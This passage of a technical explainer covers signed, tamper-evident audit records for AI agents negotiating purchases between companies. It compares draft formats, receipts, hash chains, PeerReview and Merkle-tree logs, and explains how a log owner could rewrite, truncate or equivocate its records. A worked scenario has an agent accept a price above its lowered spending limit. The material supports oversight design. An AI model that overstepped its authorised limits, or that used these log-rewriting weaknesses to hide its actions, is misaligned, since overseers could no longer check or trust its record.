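  "new_state": { "max_usd": 10000 },
  "trigger": { "type": "limit_reduced" },
  "actor": { "type": "user", "id": "manager-8" }
}
```

All records of the same negotiation share a `trace_id`, and `parent_id` points to the event that led to this one. The spending limit was added for this example. The draft's own samples contain only permissions such as writing to a calendar, so two companies that wanted to record a limit in dollars would have to agree on how to write it.

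The trace identifier may be harder to supply here than the draft suggests. A manager who lowers a limit does so for the agent as a whole, in an access system that may hold no information about negotiation servers-27. The system could then file a correct record without the identifier, and an auditor who searched by identifier would miss it. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a search interface that would also find records by agent and by time range, which would solve this problem if the buyer let the auditor use it.

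The draft is also unclear about who writes an action record. According to one passage, the agent writes it, while outside services make "service records", which are not among the four types. However, the definition of an action record places it where the action took effect, which in this deal is the supplier's order system. A finished standard would have to resolve this because, although the difference is minor within a single company, in a deal between two companies it determines whether the evidence of the acceptance comes from the buyer or the supplier.

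Version 01 of the draft, dated 7 September 2026, is a proposal by two individuals, who label its field names and encodings as placeholders. They list detailed formats for the four record types among the specifications still to be written. A developer could build a prototype from the draft today, but two developers working separately would probably need some translation to read each other's records.

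### Other proposed formats

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft from March 2026, defines 11 mandatory fields, including the agent's identifier and software version, the type of action, its outcome, and the hash of the previous record. Its seven action types include calling a tool, making a decision and delegating a task. The format is detailed enough for developers to implement now. It mostly stores hashes of inputs and outputs rather than the data itself. This protects privacy, but an auditor can't read details such as the price in a transaction unless someone supplies the original message.

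For a dispute between companies, the more serious gap is that neither the mandatory nor the optional fields include the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. A record can include the method the agent used to prove its authority, such as a bearer token, but has no standard field for its spending limit. Each agent session also forms its own chain of records, so nothing would connect the buyer's log to the supplier's.

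*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), an Internet-Draft, defines a format that stores a whole conversation session in one record, with entries for messages, tool calls, tool results, the model's visible reasoning and system events. The record also identifies the model and, separately, the recording tool. The format is geared towards programming work, with fields for code repositories and for the lines of a file that an agent changed.

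The draft by Birkholz and colleagues has no dedicated record for delegation. A change of limit could be recorded as a system event, and the draft mentions permission changes as an example, but the contents of these events are free-form. One company might write "limit: 10000" and another "tier: B", so an auditor's software would have no standard field to read. This gap may follow from how Birkholz and colleagues chose their requirements. They compared 11 laws, standards and guidance documents on record-keeping and security, and extracted 11 categories of requirement that most of them share, such as timestamps, identified actors and protection against tampering. The categories do not include a record of who authorised whom.

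Birkholz is an author of both this draft and the one with four record types. Kühlewind and Birkholz name the conversation format as their main candidate for recording dialogue between users and agents. Another draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) wraps the conversation format in vCon, a container for conversation records that adds a way to describe the parties and their identities.

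Many engineers already use a fourth format, OpenTelemetry. This open-source project provides common tools and names for monitoring software. Its conventions for generative AI standardise the names of items such as the model, the tool called and the number of tokens consumed. They help a company find out why its own system is slow or failing, so they include neither signatures nor a history of permissions. Kühlewind and Birkholz say any new way of passing on audit identifiers must take OpenTelemetry into account. This makes sense because companies will be reluctant to run two systems for tracing the same request.

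The table compares the four formats. The first column covers the transparency log, an append-only log designed so that others can detect if its operator alters the history.

| | Kühlewind and Birkholz | Sharif | Birkholz and colleagues | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main fields | Actor, principal, action, time, authority, cause, delegation chain | Agent, version, session, action, outcome, time, previous record | Messages, tool calls and results, reasoning, system events, model | Model, tool, tokens used, timing, request identifiers |
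| Who signs | An auditing service separate from the agent; the agent may sign too | The agent, optionally | Whoever produces the record, after the session or at checkpoints | Nobody |
| Protection against alteration | Signatures; optional transparency log | Hash chain; optional signatures | Signature over the record | None in the conventions |
| Delegation | Its own record type | An action type naming the other agent, a hash of the task and optional conditions | No dedicated record | Links between calls, without the authority behind them |
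| Change of limit | Its own record type | No dedicated type | A system event with free-form contents | No dedicated event |
| Status | Individual draft, September 2026 | Individual draft, March 2026, with an expiry date of 29 September | Individual draft, revised August 2026 | Conventions of an open-source project |

Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposal fits the server dispute best because it is the only one with a defined place for the fact the buyer's case depends on. It is also the least finished of the four. Two companies that need a format this year could add fields for the principal and the limit to Sharif's chained records, but only their own software would be able to interpret those fields.

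A formal international standard, ISO/IEC 24970 on logging by AI systems, is further along. A joint committee of ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, is developing it. Birkholz and colleagues, who expect their own format to complement the standard, still listed it as a draft international standard at the end of August 2026. At that stage, national standards bodies comment and vote, so the text can still change before publication. The IETF has no equivalent, and a presentation of the conversation format at its 125th meeting gave the lack of a cross-vendor standard for such records as the reason for the work.

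### The cost of keeping good records

Companies might resist these formats if writing the records slowed their agents down. Nian and colleagues report a test of Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against policy and writes a signed record linked by a hash to the previous one. Across 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was under about 23 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

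The speed result is convincing for a single company. But Aegis records the immediate actor and the session without the full chain of delegation behind them, which the supplier would need most. The test therefore shows that signed records are quick to produce when one program has access to everything that goes into them. It did not measure how long it takes to collect evidence of the authority of another organisation's agent.

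Nian and colleagues also try to show how far existing software is from being auditable. They cite a scan of the code of six open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings. The scanner classed 44% as critical, and 64% of all findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The scan is weak evidence about audit records because it looked for security flaws, not missing fields, and Nian and colleagues put only 134 of the findings in the highest confidence tier. They argue indirectly that software that fails basic security checks is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. Several of the six are also research projects, such as Generative Agents and MLAgentBench, rather than products a company would use to buy servers.

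None of the earlier approaches that Nian and colleagues reviewed in the same preprint provided all five properties, and only two protected their records against tampering.

If the records are missing, an auditor may be able to recover a little from the text the agents wrote. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so that someone with the keys can later work out which agent wrote which passage. In tests with groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, agent-level attribution was only 21% to 25%, although other methods scored below 5%. Both companies would have to build the method into their agents before the deal. Even then, it could not recover the spending limit, because nobody wrote the limit into the negotiation.

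### Turning the same record into the same bytes

Two companies can adopt the same format and still fail to verify each other's signatures. A signature covers an exact sequence of bytes, but JSON, the text format that all three Internet-Drafts can use, allows the same record to be written in many ways. The fields can come in any order, with or without spaces between them, and the number 14000 can also be written as 14000.0 or 1.4e4.

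The small keys from the earlier example of a digital signature show what goes wrong. Suppose the buyer's agent signs this record:

`{"price":14000}`

The toy hash adds up the standard numeric codes of the characters (123 for the opening brace, 34 for a quotation mark, and so on) and keeps the remainder after dividing by 53. The codes add up to 1,150, so the hash is 37. The agent raises 37 to the 7th power, divides the result by 55 and sends the remainder, 38, as its signature.

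The supplier's order system reads the record and stores the price in a database column for decimal numbers. Months later it exports the record for the auditor:

`{"price":14000.0}`

The two extra characters raise the total to 1,244 and change the hash to 25. The auditor's verifier raises the signature to the 3rd power, divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 37. Because 37 does not match the hash of 25, the verifier rejects the acceptance, although the signature is genuine and nobody has changed the price.

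Unlike the toy hash, a real hash depends on the order of the characters, so the hashes will also differ if one program writes `{"price":14000,"currency":"USD"}` and another puts the currency first. A buyer who wants to escape the deal can then point to the failed signature check. Under Sharif's draft, verifiers should flag a log as tampered with if a hash in the chain does not match, so a harmless difference in formatting could make an honest company appear to have altered its records.

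**Canonicalisation** solves this by having each program rewrite a record according to the same rules before hashing it, so that every record has only one permitted form. Sharif requires a published set of rules, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (RFC 8785), and forbids any other. The scheme removes optional spaces, sorts the fields by name, and fixes how to write numbers and special characters. However the supplier's database formatted the price, both programs would write `{"price":14000}` and get the same hash.

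The programs must also hash the same parts of each record. In Sharif's format, an agent leaves out the signature field when it signs a record, since the signature does not exist yet. When it links the next record to this one, it hashes the whole record, including the signature. A developer who leaves the signature out both times will produce logs that other developers' verifiers report as broken. Another field requires a hash of "the serialized parameters" of a tool call, but its definition does not specify how to serialise them, so two careful developers could follow the draft and get different results. Such mistakes are easier to find by running two programs on the same records than by reading the specification.

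Birkholz and colleagues take a different approach, in which the signer produces the bytes once and signs them, and everyone else keeps those exact bytes. The verifier checks the signature before interpreting the contents. The supplier can store the price in its database in any format, as long as it also keeps the original bytes. If it keeps only the database entry, an auditor cannot check the signature.

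Keeping the original bytes seems safer for messages that one company signs and sends to the other, because it requires less agreement between their programs. Canonicalisation is still necessary when each company builds its own copy of the agreed terms and the two compare hashes to check that the copies match. Kühlewind and Birkholz have not yet chosen an encoding.

Neither method helps if the programs record one fact as two different values. The conversation format accepts a time either as text or as the number of milliseconds since the start of 1970. One record could therefore give the time of Thursday's acceptance as "2026-09-17T15:30:00Z" and another as 1789659000000. Both are correct, but canonicalisation does not make them match, because one is text and the other is a number. Sharif allows only text but accepts any time zone, so two records can give the same moment as 15:30 London time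 and 16:30 Paris time. An auditor's software has to convert the times to the same format and time zone before it compares them.

### The same word with two meanings

Two companies can hold identical records and interpret them differently. Suppose both agents sign a record containing `"delivery": "2026-09-30"`. The supplier hands the servers to a carrier on 29 September, and they reach the buyer on 3 October. The supplier takes delivery to mean handing the goods over for transport, so it considers the delivery a day early, while the buyer takes it to mean arrival and considers it three days late. The checks described so far would not detect this disagreement, because the records match and both signatures are valid.

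Reid and colleagues call this miscommunication at a handoff and note that it is silent, since each agent acts on its own interpretation. Besides "authorised", which the buyer and the supplier could understand differently, they give "deadline" as an example. They also note that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, treats the difference as something an attacker can exploit in its security taxonomy. A dishonest supplier could choose an ambiguous word on purpose and decide later what it meant.

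The audit formats themselves have this problem. All three Internet-Drafts have a field that points to a record's "parent". In Kühlewind's and Birkholz's drafts, the parent is the event that caused the recorded one. In Sharif's, it is the previous record in the log. If the agent checked the weather between receiving an offer and accepting it, the parent of the acceptance would be the offer in the first two formats and the weather check in Sharif's. Software that copied the field from one format to another without translating it would give the auditor a false account of why the agent acted.

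Reid and colleagues propose several remedies, most of which depend on an agreement between the companies. The first is a shared vocabulary that defines words such as "delivery", "place order" and "authorise payment". International trade already has one for delivery, the International Chamber of Commerce's Incoterms rules, which let the parties choose between short codes. Under FCA, the seller delivers by handing the goods to the buyer's carrier, and under DAP, by having them ready for unloading at the agreed destination. If the record had contained "DAP" and the buyer's address, the auditor would know that the servers were late.

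The marketplace can also enforce a schema, a fixed list of fields and permitted values, and reject any message that does not fit. This catches a missing delivery date or a price without a currency but, as Reid and colleagues acknowledge, not a correctly filled field that the two sides understand differently. They therefore recommend that the companies test their agents together in a shared environment before relying on them, which could expose a misunderstanding while it is still easy to fix.

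A schema becomes more useful if the agents have to confirm the terms in detail before they commit. For "delivery", a structured confirmation would state which event counts as delivery, where and by what time it must happen, in which time zone, and what evidence will prove it. Both agents would sign the confirmation. Repeating the word back to the supplier would not show that both agents mean the same thing by it. The same approach works for "authorised". The record can give the limit, the time of the last check and the name of the system that did the checking, rather than a yes or no, and the auditor can draw the conclusion. An authorization transition record already takes this approach, since it gives the old and new limits without a verdict on the purchase.

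These remedies work best for terms that somebody anticipated. In a multi-day negotiation, the agents may invent a condition that no schema covers, such as a discount if the buyer accepts "equivalent" processors, and record it in a free-text field. A language model also has to apply the definitions, and Reid and colleagues warn that an agent may misinterpret what its principal committed to under the shared agreement. An agent could enter "DAP" because the form required a code, without planning for the cost of transport to the buyer's door.

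For the cases that remain, Reid and colleagues suggest a clause that establishes in advance whose reading is authoritative, so that the two companies do not each insist that their own agents were right. The auditor also needs to know which definitions applied on the day of the transaction. If the marketplace changes its meaning of "delivery" in October, the auditor of a September record must still be able to find the old meaning. Each record should therefore include the vocabulary version, and each company should keep a copy of that version.

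## Signed receipts and tamper-evident logs

Each party to a deal needs to hold records signed by the other. The supplier cannot enforce the $14,000 deal if the signed acceptance exists only in the buyer's files, and the buyer's outbox does not prove that the acceptance arrived. The basic tool is the counterparty receipt, a signed acknowledgement by one party that it received or agreed to a specific message. The receipt contains the message's hash, so nobody can later attach it to a different message.

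### What each side can prove if the exchange stops

With receipts, the server purchase would take four signed messages. The table shows where the two companies stand if the exchange stops after each one.

| Last message to arrive | The buyer can prove that | The supplier can prove that |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Supplier's offer | The supplier offered the servers for $14,000 | Nothing about the buyer |
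| 2. Buyer's receipt for the offer | The supplier made the offer | The buyer received the offer |
| 3. Buyer's acceptance | The supplier made the offer, but not that the acceptance arrived | The buyer accepted at $14,000 |
| 4. Supplier's receipt for the acceptance | The supplier received the acceptance | The buyer accepted at $14,000 |

The buyer is most exposed after message 3. If server prices rise the next day, the supplier can claim that the acceptance never arrived and sell the stock to someone else. If prices fall, the supplier can produce the acceptance and demand payment. The buyer has a similar choice after message 1, but the supplier grants that choice knowingly and can limit it with an expiry date on the offer.

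More receipts would not solve this. Suppose a fixed sequence of messages left both companies with the proof they need, and neither could gain by stopping early. The sender of the final message gets nothing in return for it, so the sender must already have its proof. If the recipient still needs that message, the sender can gain by withholding it. If not, the companies can drop it, and the same argument applies to the message before. Repeating the argument removes every message, yet two companies that never exchanged anything cannot hold each other's signatures. Even and Yacobi published an impossibility result of this kind in 1980, and Pagnia and Gärtner a more general one in 1999.

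Waiting longer for the missing message doesn't help either, because if a network has no upper limit on delays, a company can never tell whether its counterparty is slow or has stopped (Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, *Fair Exchange*). Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange remains impossible even when the network keeps to known time limits, unless there is a participant whom everyone trusts from the start. Randomised protocols can shrink the advantage of whoever stops first, but they need many messages and usually assume that both sides have similar computing power.

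### Using a third party only when something goes wrong

The simplest solution is for the marketplace to collect both signatures and release them together. It would then have to handle every deal, and no deal could close while its system was down. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed an "optimistic" protocol that needs a third party only if one side cheats or crashes. Either side can still force the exchange to end promptly and fairly without the other's cooperation.

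Such protocols can use verifiable escrow. The buyer encrypts its signed acceptance so that only the marketplace can open it, and attaches a mathematical proof that the sealed file contains a valid signature on these terms. The supplier can check the proof without opening the file. A simplified version for the server purchase would go like this:

1. The buyer sends its acceptance, sealed.
2. The supplier sends its receipt, sealed.
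3. The buyer sends the acceptance in readable form.
4. The supplier sends the receipt in readable form.

The marketplace takes part only if an agent misbehaves or the network fails. If the supplier never answers the sealed acceptance, the buyer asks the marketplace to cancel, and the marketplace will refuse to open either file. If the buyer goes silent after step 2, the supplier takes both sealed files to the marketplace, which opens them and gives each side the other's signature, unless the buyer has already cancelled. If the supplier goes silent after step 3, the buyer can have the sealed receipt opened in the same way. The marketplace must record each decision so that it never cancels a deal for one side and completes it for the other.

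This works because the marketplace can supply a missing signature, which Pagnia and colleagues call a generatable item. The marketplace cannot generate a rack of servers, so if the supplier signs everything but never ships, the marketplace can at best arrange compensation, for example from a deposit. Pagnia and colleagues also describe a weaker kind of fairness, in which the honest party gets only proof that it followed the protocol and must take that proof to an arbiter or court. They warned that in most countries it was still unclear what a court would accept as such proof.

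### Why the owner of a hash chain can rewrite it

Receipts cover only what passed between the two agents, so they don't record that the buyer lowered its limit in its own access system. An auditor therefore needs a log of internal events that the buyer could not have changed after the dispute began.

A hash chain that the buyer keeps and signs itself is not enough to make a log tamper-evident. In a toy version, you get each new hash by doubling the previous one, adding the amount in the new entry, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 53. If the buyer never cut its limit but inserts a false cut into its log after the deal, it can recompute and re-sign the hashes from that entry onward, and the altered chain will still pass a check.

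| Entry | Hash in the original log | Hash in the rewritten log |
|---|---|---|
| Limit set at $20,000 | 19 | 19 |
| Offer of $14,000 received | 46 | 46 |
| Limit cut to $10,000 | (no such entry) | 22 |
| Offer accepted at $14,000 | 47 | 52 |

If an outsider inserted the extra line, the acceptance would still contain the hash 47, but a verifier would calculate 52. The buyer, however, can replace the 47 with 52 and sign the log again. It can also delete the acceptance from the end of the log, and the remaining entries will still form a valid chain.

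The log in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* has both weaknesses, as Nguyen and Husain acknowledge. In their tests, the verifier caught a forged signature and every change they made to an entry's agent, model, time, tool or arguments. It missed entries deleted from the end of the log because nothing records how long the chain should be. Partners also don't hold each other's latest hashes, which would expose a rewritten log. Nguyen and Husain suggest using outside witnesses and storing the log's hashes elsewhere, among other remedies, but they have built neither.

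In the toy example, the supplier would need only the number 47. With a real hash function, it would need 32 bytes, which the buyer's agent could include in each message it signs. This would also help an honest buyer. Suppose its agent received the offer on Tuesday, its manager cut the limit on Wednesday and the agent accepted on Thursday. If the access system and the agent write to the same log, the hash in Thursday's acceptance covers the cut, but the one in Tuesday's receipt doesn't. The auditor can then conclude, without trusting the buyer's clock, that the buyer logged the cut between those two messages.

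### PeerReview: exchanging commitments and replaying logs

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) built this exchange of hashes into PeerReview, a working system for networks whose members do not trust one another. They tested it on a file server, a video-streaming network and a peer-to-peer email service.

Each participant keeps its own log. The hash of entry *k* is

h(k) = H( h(k−1) ‖ s(k) ‖ t(k) ‖ H(c(k)) )

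where H is the hash function, s is the entry's sequence number, t its type and c its content, and ‖ means joining the items end to end. PeerReview then uses these hashes in four ways.

- *Commitment.* The sender logs a message, signs the entry's number and hash, and attaches the signature to the message. The recipient logs the message together with that signature, and returns a receipt with a signed hash of its own. Each signature commits its maker to the whole log up to that point. Nobody can invent an incoming message, because the entry must contain the sender's signature.
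- *Witnesses.* Each participant has a set of witnesses, who inspect its log. Anyone who receives a signed hash from the buyer forwards it to the buyer's witnesses. They ask the buyer for all the entries between the oldest and newest hashes and check that every hash they hold fits on a single chain. This exposes a buyer that keeps one log for the supplier and another for its bank.
- *Replay.* A witness runs a reference copy of the participant's software from a saved state, feeds it the inputs in the log and compares the outputs. Any difference proves a fault, and others can check the evidence for themselves.
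- *Challenges.* If a receipt fails to arrive, the sender takes the message to the recipient's witnesses, who pass it on. Honest participants treat the recipient as suspect until it answers.

Challenges don't overcome the impossibility of fair exchange, since the supplier can still receive the buyer's acceptance and not respond. But they make the supplier's silence public, and participants can refuse to deal with a suspect.

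PeerReview offers two guarantees. First, if a participant breaks the protocol in a way that affects an honest one, the honest participants will eventually expose or permanently suspect either the culprit or an accomplice. Second, they will never expose or permanently suspect an honest participant. The first guarantee requires every participant to be honest or have at least one honest witness. Both also require that messages get through if the sender keeps trying, that nobody can forge a signature, and that the software is deterministic, meaning the same starting state and inputs always produce the same outputs.

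PeerReview's overhead depends mainly on the number of witnesses. Signing and checking raised the time for an empty request to the file server from 0.08 to 1.6 milliseconds, a negligible delay for a language-model agent. With two witnesses per server, throughput fell to about a third because each server also had to replay the work of two others. Servers that saved their audits for quiet periods could still handle short bursts at almost full speed. In the email system, five witnesses per participant increased average traffic from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second. Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that the email system could grow to about 130 participants if a tenth of them might be faulty and PeerReview had to catch every fault. Accepting a one-in-a-million chance of missing a fault raised the limit to more than 10,000.

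### Why replay fits language models badly

A language model usually picks each word at random from a weighted list, so a witness who replays an honest negotiation will probably get different sentences and perhaps a different price. PeerReview handles ordinary randomness by recording the seed, the number a program uses to generate its random choices. For a language model, the witness would also need the same model weights and hardware that rounds numbers the same way. Many companies rent their model from a provider that does not release the weights and may have retired that version before the dispute.

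Haeberlen and colleagues let developers choose which parts of a system to replay, which suggests a compromise. The log can treat the model's answers as outside inputs, and the witness can replay only the ordinary code around the model, such as the code that checks limits, fills in order forms and sends messages. This would prove that the agent's software turned a given answer into a given acceptance, but not that the model gave that answer. PeerReview has the same limitation with any outside input, and Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale.

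Even a perfect replay would have found no fault in the buyer's agent. PeerReview defines a fault as a departure from the reference software, and the buyer's software checked the limit only once, at the start, so the witness's copy would also have accepted at $14,000. To find the error, the auditor must compare the records with a rule, such as "no purchase above the current limit". PeerReview allows this because its log and replay are separate components, and an auditor can use the log alone.

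Using trading partners as witnesses, as Haeberlen and colleagues suggest for federated systems, also creates a commercial problem. A supplier that inspected the buyer's log during the negotiation would learn that the agent could spend $20,000 and would have little reason to settle for $14,000. The exchange of signed hashes is the most useful part of PeerReview for two trading companies, because it reveals nothing until somebody opens the logs.

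### Merkle trees: short proofs from a long log

Companies can also register their records in a transparency log that somebody else runs. A plain hash chain would be clumsy for this. To prove that the log contains a particular record, the operator would have to provide a hash for every later entry so that the verifier could recalculate the chain up to the present. If a million entries followed, the hashes would total 32 megabytes.

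A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The operator hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one hash is left, called the root. In this tree of eight records, "5–6" stands for the hash that covers records 5 and 6:

```
                 root
             /          \
         1–4              5–8
        /   \            /   \
     1–2     3–4      5–6     7–8
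     / \     / \      / \     / \
    1   2   3   4    5   6   7   8
```

An *inclusion proof* shows that a record is in the tree. For record 8, the operator supplies three hashes: 7, 5–6 and 1–4. The verifier hashes record 8 and combines the result with 7 to get 7–8. It then combines 7–8 with 5–6 to get 5–8, and 5–8 with 1–4 to get the root. If this root matches the one the operator signed, the record is in the log.

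Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the inclusion proof, so a log of one million records (about 2^20) needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The signed root and the inclusion proof together form a log receipt, which proves that the log holds a record at a given position. The supplier can store the receipt with the record and show both to an auditor years later, even if the log has closed.

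A *consistency proof* shows that the operator has only added records since an earlier date. Suppose the log had six records when the supplier last looked and now has eight. The operator supplies hashes covering records 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The supplier combines the first two to calculate the old root and uses all three to calculate the new one. If both match the signed roots, records 1 to 6 are unchanged and in the same order. For a million records, this also takes only about 20 hashes.

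### Equivocation, and the witnesses who expose it

A dishonest operator can equivocate, which means showing different versions of the same history to different parties. It might keep two trees, showing the supplier a log with the buyer's acceptance in position 8 and the buyer a log with an unrelated record there. Each company would receive a valid proof that matched a properly signed root, so neither could detect the equivocation alone.

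The buyer and the supplier can compare signed roots to detect whether the log's operator has shown them different histories. Two different signed roots for a log of eight records prove that the operator cheated, and anyone with the operator's public key can verify this. If the roots come from logs of different lengths, the companies can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator cannot produce for two separate histories. But the buyer and the supplier may not think to compare roots until they are in dispute.

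Independent witnesses can do this routinely. They have much less to do than witnesses in PeerReview because they don't read the records or replay anything. Each witness keeps the last root it saw, asks for a consistency proof whenever the operator publishes a new one, and countersigns the new root if the proof holds. Companies then accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. If the rule is three out of five, the operator would need signatures from two groups of three to get two conflicting roots accepted. Any two such groups share at least one witness, who would have to sign both histories, so the operator cannot do this if all the witnesses are honest.

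### Certificate Transparency

Transparency logs already work at a large scale on the web. A browser trusts a website because a certificate authority has signed a statement linking the site's name to its key. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued false certificates for Google and other sites, and browsers accepted them. In response, engineers at Google developed Certificate Transparency, in which authorities submit their certificates to public Merkle-tree logs. Chrome, Safari and other browsers now reject a publicly trusted certificate unless it comes with signed promises from log operators to include it. The logs can't detect false certificates, but a domain's owner can search them for certificates it never requested.

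Two of the conditions behind this success are missing from trade between companies. Certificates are public anyway, whereas prices and spending limits are confidential. Browsers also enforce logging by rejecting certificates that haven't been logged, and nobody yet does the equivalent for agents. A supplier could do it by refusing any acceptance that arrives without a log receipt, but it would lose sales until its customers had adopted the same system.

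### SCITT: a finished standard with an unwritten application

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) extends the idea from certificates to signed statements of any kind. The IETF published the architecture in June 2026 as RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). It is a Proposed Standard, the first of the IETF's two levels of standard, so it has passed public review and has the IETF's consensus. None of the agent audit formats in the Internet-Drafts has reached that stage.

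If the supplier wanted to register its record of the acceptance, it would go through these steps:

1. The supplier signs the record and labels it with its own name (the issuer) and an identifier for the deal (the subject).
2. The log operator checks the signature, and checks the record against its registration policy, a set of published rules about what it accepts. The policy must itself be in the log, so that an auditor can find out which rules applied at the time.
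3. The operator adds the record to the log and returns a log receipt.
4. The supplier attaches the receipt to the record. Anyone who has the operator's public key can then check it offline.

The supplier can submit a hash of the record instead of the record. It can also register the same statement in several logs and attach all the receipts. Each statement has a single issuer, so the offer and the acceptance would be separate statements. The two companies would have to agree on a common subject to link them.

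The SCITT standard, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, leaves some choices to the log's operator. Log receipts must support inclusion proofs, but support for consistency proofs is optional. The operator must not show different parties conflicting versions of the log, but may choose how to ensure this, for example with trusted hardware or with several computers that must agree. An auditor who relies on a log without consistency proofs may have to download all its entries and rebuild the tree. The standard also lets an operator whose signing key has been stolen roll the log back to a point before the theft. A company that registered a record after that point should keep its own copy and be ready to submit it again.

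Timing matters most for the server purchase. Entries in a SCITT log need not appear in the order companies signed them, unless the operator promises this in its policy. If the buyer signed its cut on Wednesday and registered it on Friday, the log would prove only that the cut existed by Friday, a day after the acceptance. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want important records registered before they leave the system that produced them, or as soon as the network allows.

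Their draft names SCITT as the standard way to make agent audit records undeniable, but it lists the rules for doing so, including who may register records and in which formats, as a future specification. The SCITT standard itself details only one use, the software supply chain. Two companies could register their agents' records in a SCITT log now, but they would have to write their own rules.

### Choosing where to keep the evidence

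Companies can choose from four broad arrangements. In the table, a blockchain registry means a log that many operators store together and add to only when enough of them agree.

| | What the auditor has to trust | Cost | Who learns about the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private logs | Each company's account of its own history | Lowest | Nobody outside, until an audit |
| Mutual copies | That the two companies have not colluded | A signature and a hash per message, and storage for the other side's records | The counterparty, which sees whatever it stores |
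| Neutral log | The operator, or enough witnesses to catch it | A service to run or pay for, and a registration for each record | The operator and anyone who can read the log |
| Blockchain registry | That enough of the operators are honest | Usually the highest, since many computers process every entry | Every operator, or everyone if the registry is public |

Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a form of mutual copying in which each agent runs its own record store and sends its records to the other's store over their existing connection. They note that this requires more trust in the two companies than an independent store would. The extra trust does little harm in a dispute between the two, because their interests are opposed. If the buyer alters its version, the supplier has a signed copy and a strong incentive to produce it.

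Records kept only by the two trading companies offer less protection when the injured party is someone else. A buyer and a supplier who want to deceive a tax authority can rewrite both sets together. A neutral log would expose them, as long as they had registered the originals. It also helps if one company loses its files or goes out of business. The marketplace is the obvious operator for the log, but if it earns a commission from suppliers, it isn't neutral in their disputes, and outside witnesses become more important. Companies can also require receipts from logs with different operators.

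Registering only hashes keeps the price of a deal out of the log, but Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that each registration still reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time. A competitor who saw a supplier register 40 records in the last week of a quarter could draw conclusions from that alone.

A blockchain registry adds little in most of these cases. Agreement among many operators is valuable when discovering a false entry later would be too late, as with a digital currency, where someone could spend the same coin twice. For audit records, it is generally enough that an operator who cheats leaves proof of it, and a Merkle tree with a few witnesses achieves this far more simply.

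For the server purchase, the easiest useful step is to put the latest hash of each company's log into every signed message. Companies could add a neutral log later for large deals, or where a regulator or insurer also relies on the records.

### False entries and missing ones

A log preserves what somebody wrote and roughly when, whether or not it was true. SCITT's designers say that registering a statement only proves that its issuer produced it. Suppose the buyer lets its agent spend $20,000 but logs a cut in that limit to $10,000 in the middle of every negotiation. It ignores the entry if it likes the deal, but if prices fall, it uses the entry to claim that the agent overspent. The entry would be genuine, in the right place and older than the dispute, and every hash, receipt and witness check would pass. The supplier would need protection from outside the log, such as a permit for the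 exact order, signed by the buyer's approval service.

A log also cannot show an event that nobody recorded, such as a phone call about the lower limit. Companies can also register only the records that suit them. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues advise against accepting any signed statement that lacks a receipt from a trusted log, but that rule works only for statements that someone needs others to accept. The buyer needs the supplier to accept its order, so it will register the order. It has no such reason to register an internal warning that its agent was using an old limit. An auditor can find some of these gaps by comparing the two companies' records, but cannot find an event that both left out this way.

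## Joining the two sides' records without exposing confidential data

To compare the buyer's records with the supplier's, an auditor must first find the entries that belong to the same deal. If the two companies number their deals differently, the result is the broken attribution chain that Reid and colleagues describe. The usual remedy is to attach shared identifiers to every message, but those identifiers can reveal more to a trading partner than the buyer wants to share.

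### How the audit context travels

In Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft, each request carries an audit context, a small set of identifiers that the receiving company copies into its own records. It can travel in the headers of a web request, which are lines of data sent ahead of the message itself. With the draft's provisional header names, the $14,000 acceptance might reach the supplier with these lines:

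```
Audit-Trace-ID: servers-27
Audit-Parent-ID: int-2
Audit-Actor: procurement-agent
Audit-On-Behalf-Of: buyer
Audit-Delegation-Chain: manager-8, procurement-agent
```

The trace and parent identifiers work as they do in the audit records, and the parent here is the supplier's offer. The next two lines give the acting agent and its principal, and the last gives the delegation chain. A sixth header would point to the agent's current permissions. The supplier's order system stores these identifiers with its record of the acceptance. When the system replies, it lists that record as the parent. No central service joins the records, so the method works only if every participant passes on the identifiers.

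The draft also allows the agent's access token to carry the context. The issuer signs the token, so the agent cannot alter the context, but an agent may use the same token for many requests. A token issued on Monday and reused on Thursday would still identify Monday's event as the parent of Thursday's acceptance. Headers can change with every message, but unless the agent signs them, they are only as trustworthy as whoever wrote them.

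Engineers already follow requests through their own systems with W3C Trace Context, a web standard for passing on trace identifiers. Kühlewind and Birkholz consider it a possible basis for joining the two sides' records, but it would need extra fields for identity, delegation and permissions.

### Rebuilding the order of events

The auditor collects every record with the identifier servers-27 and connects each one to its parent. The five records of the server purchase form a tree:

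```
int-1  Manager asks for servers
├── del-1  Manager grants $20,000
│   └── auth-1  Limit falls to $10,000
└── int-2  Supplier offers $14,000
    └── act-1  Agent accepts $14,000
```

Each event must have come after its parent, whatever times the clocks recorded. The tree therefore proves that the offer came before the acceptance. The cut and the acceptance are on different branches, so the tree does not show which of them came first. To determine that, the auditor has to compare a time from the buyer's clock with one from the supplier's.

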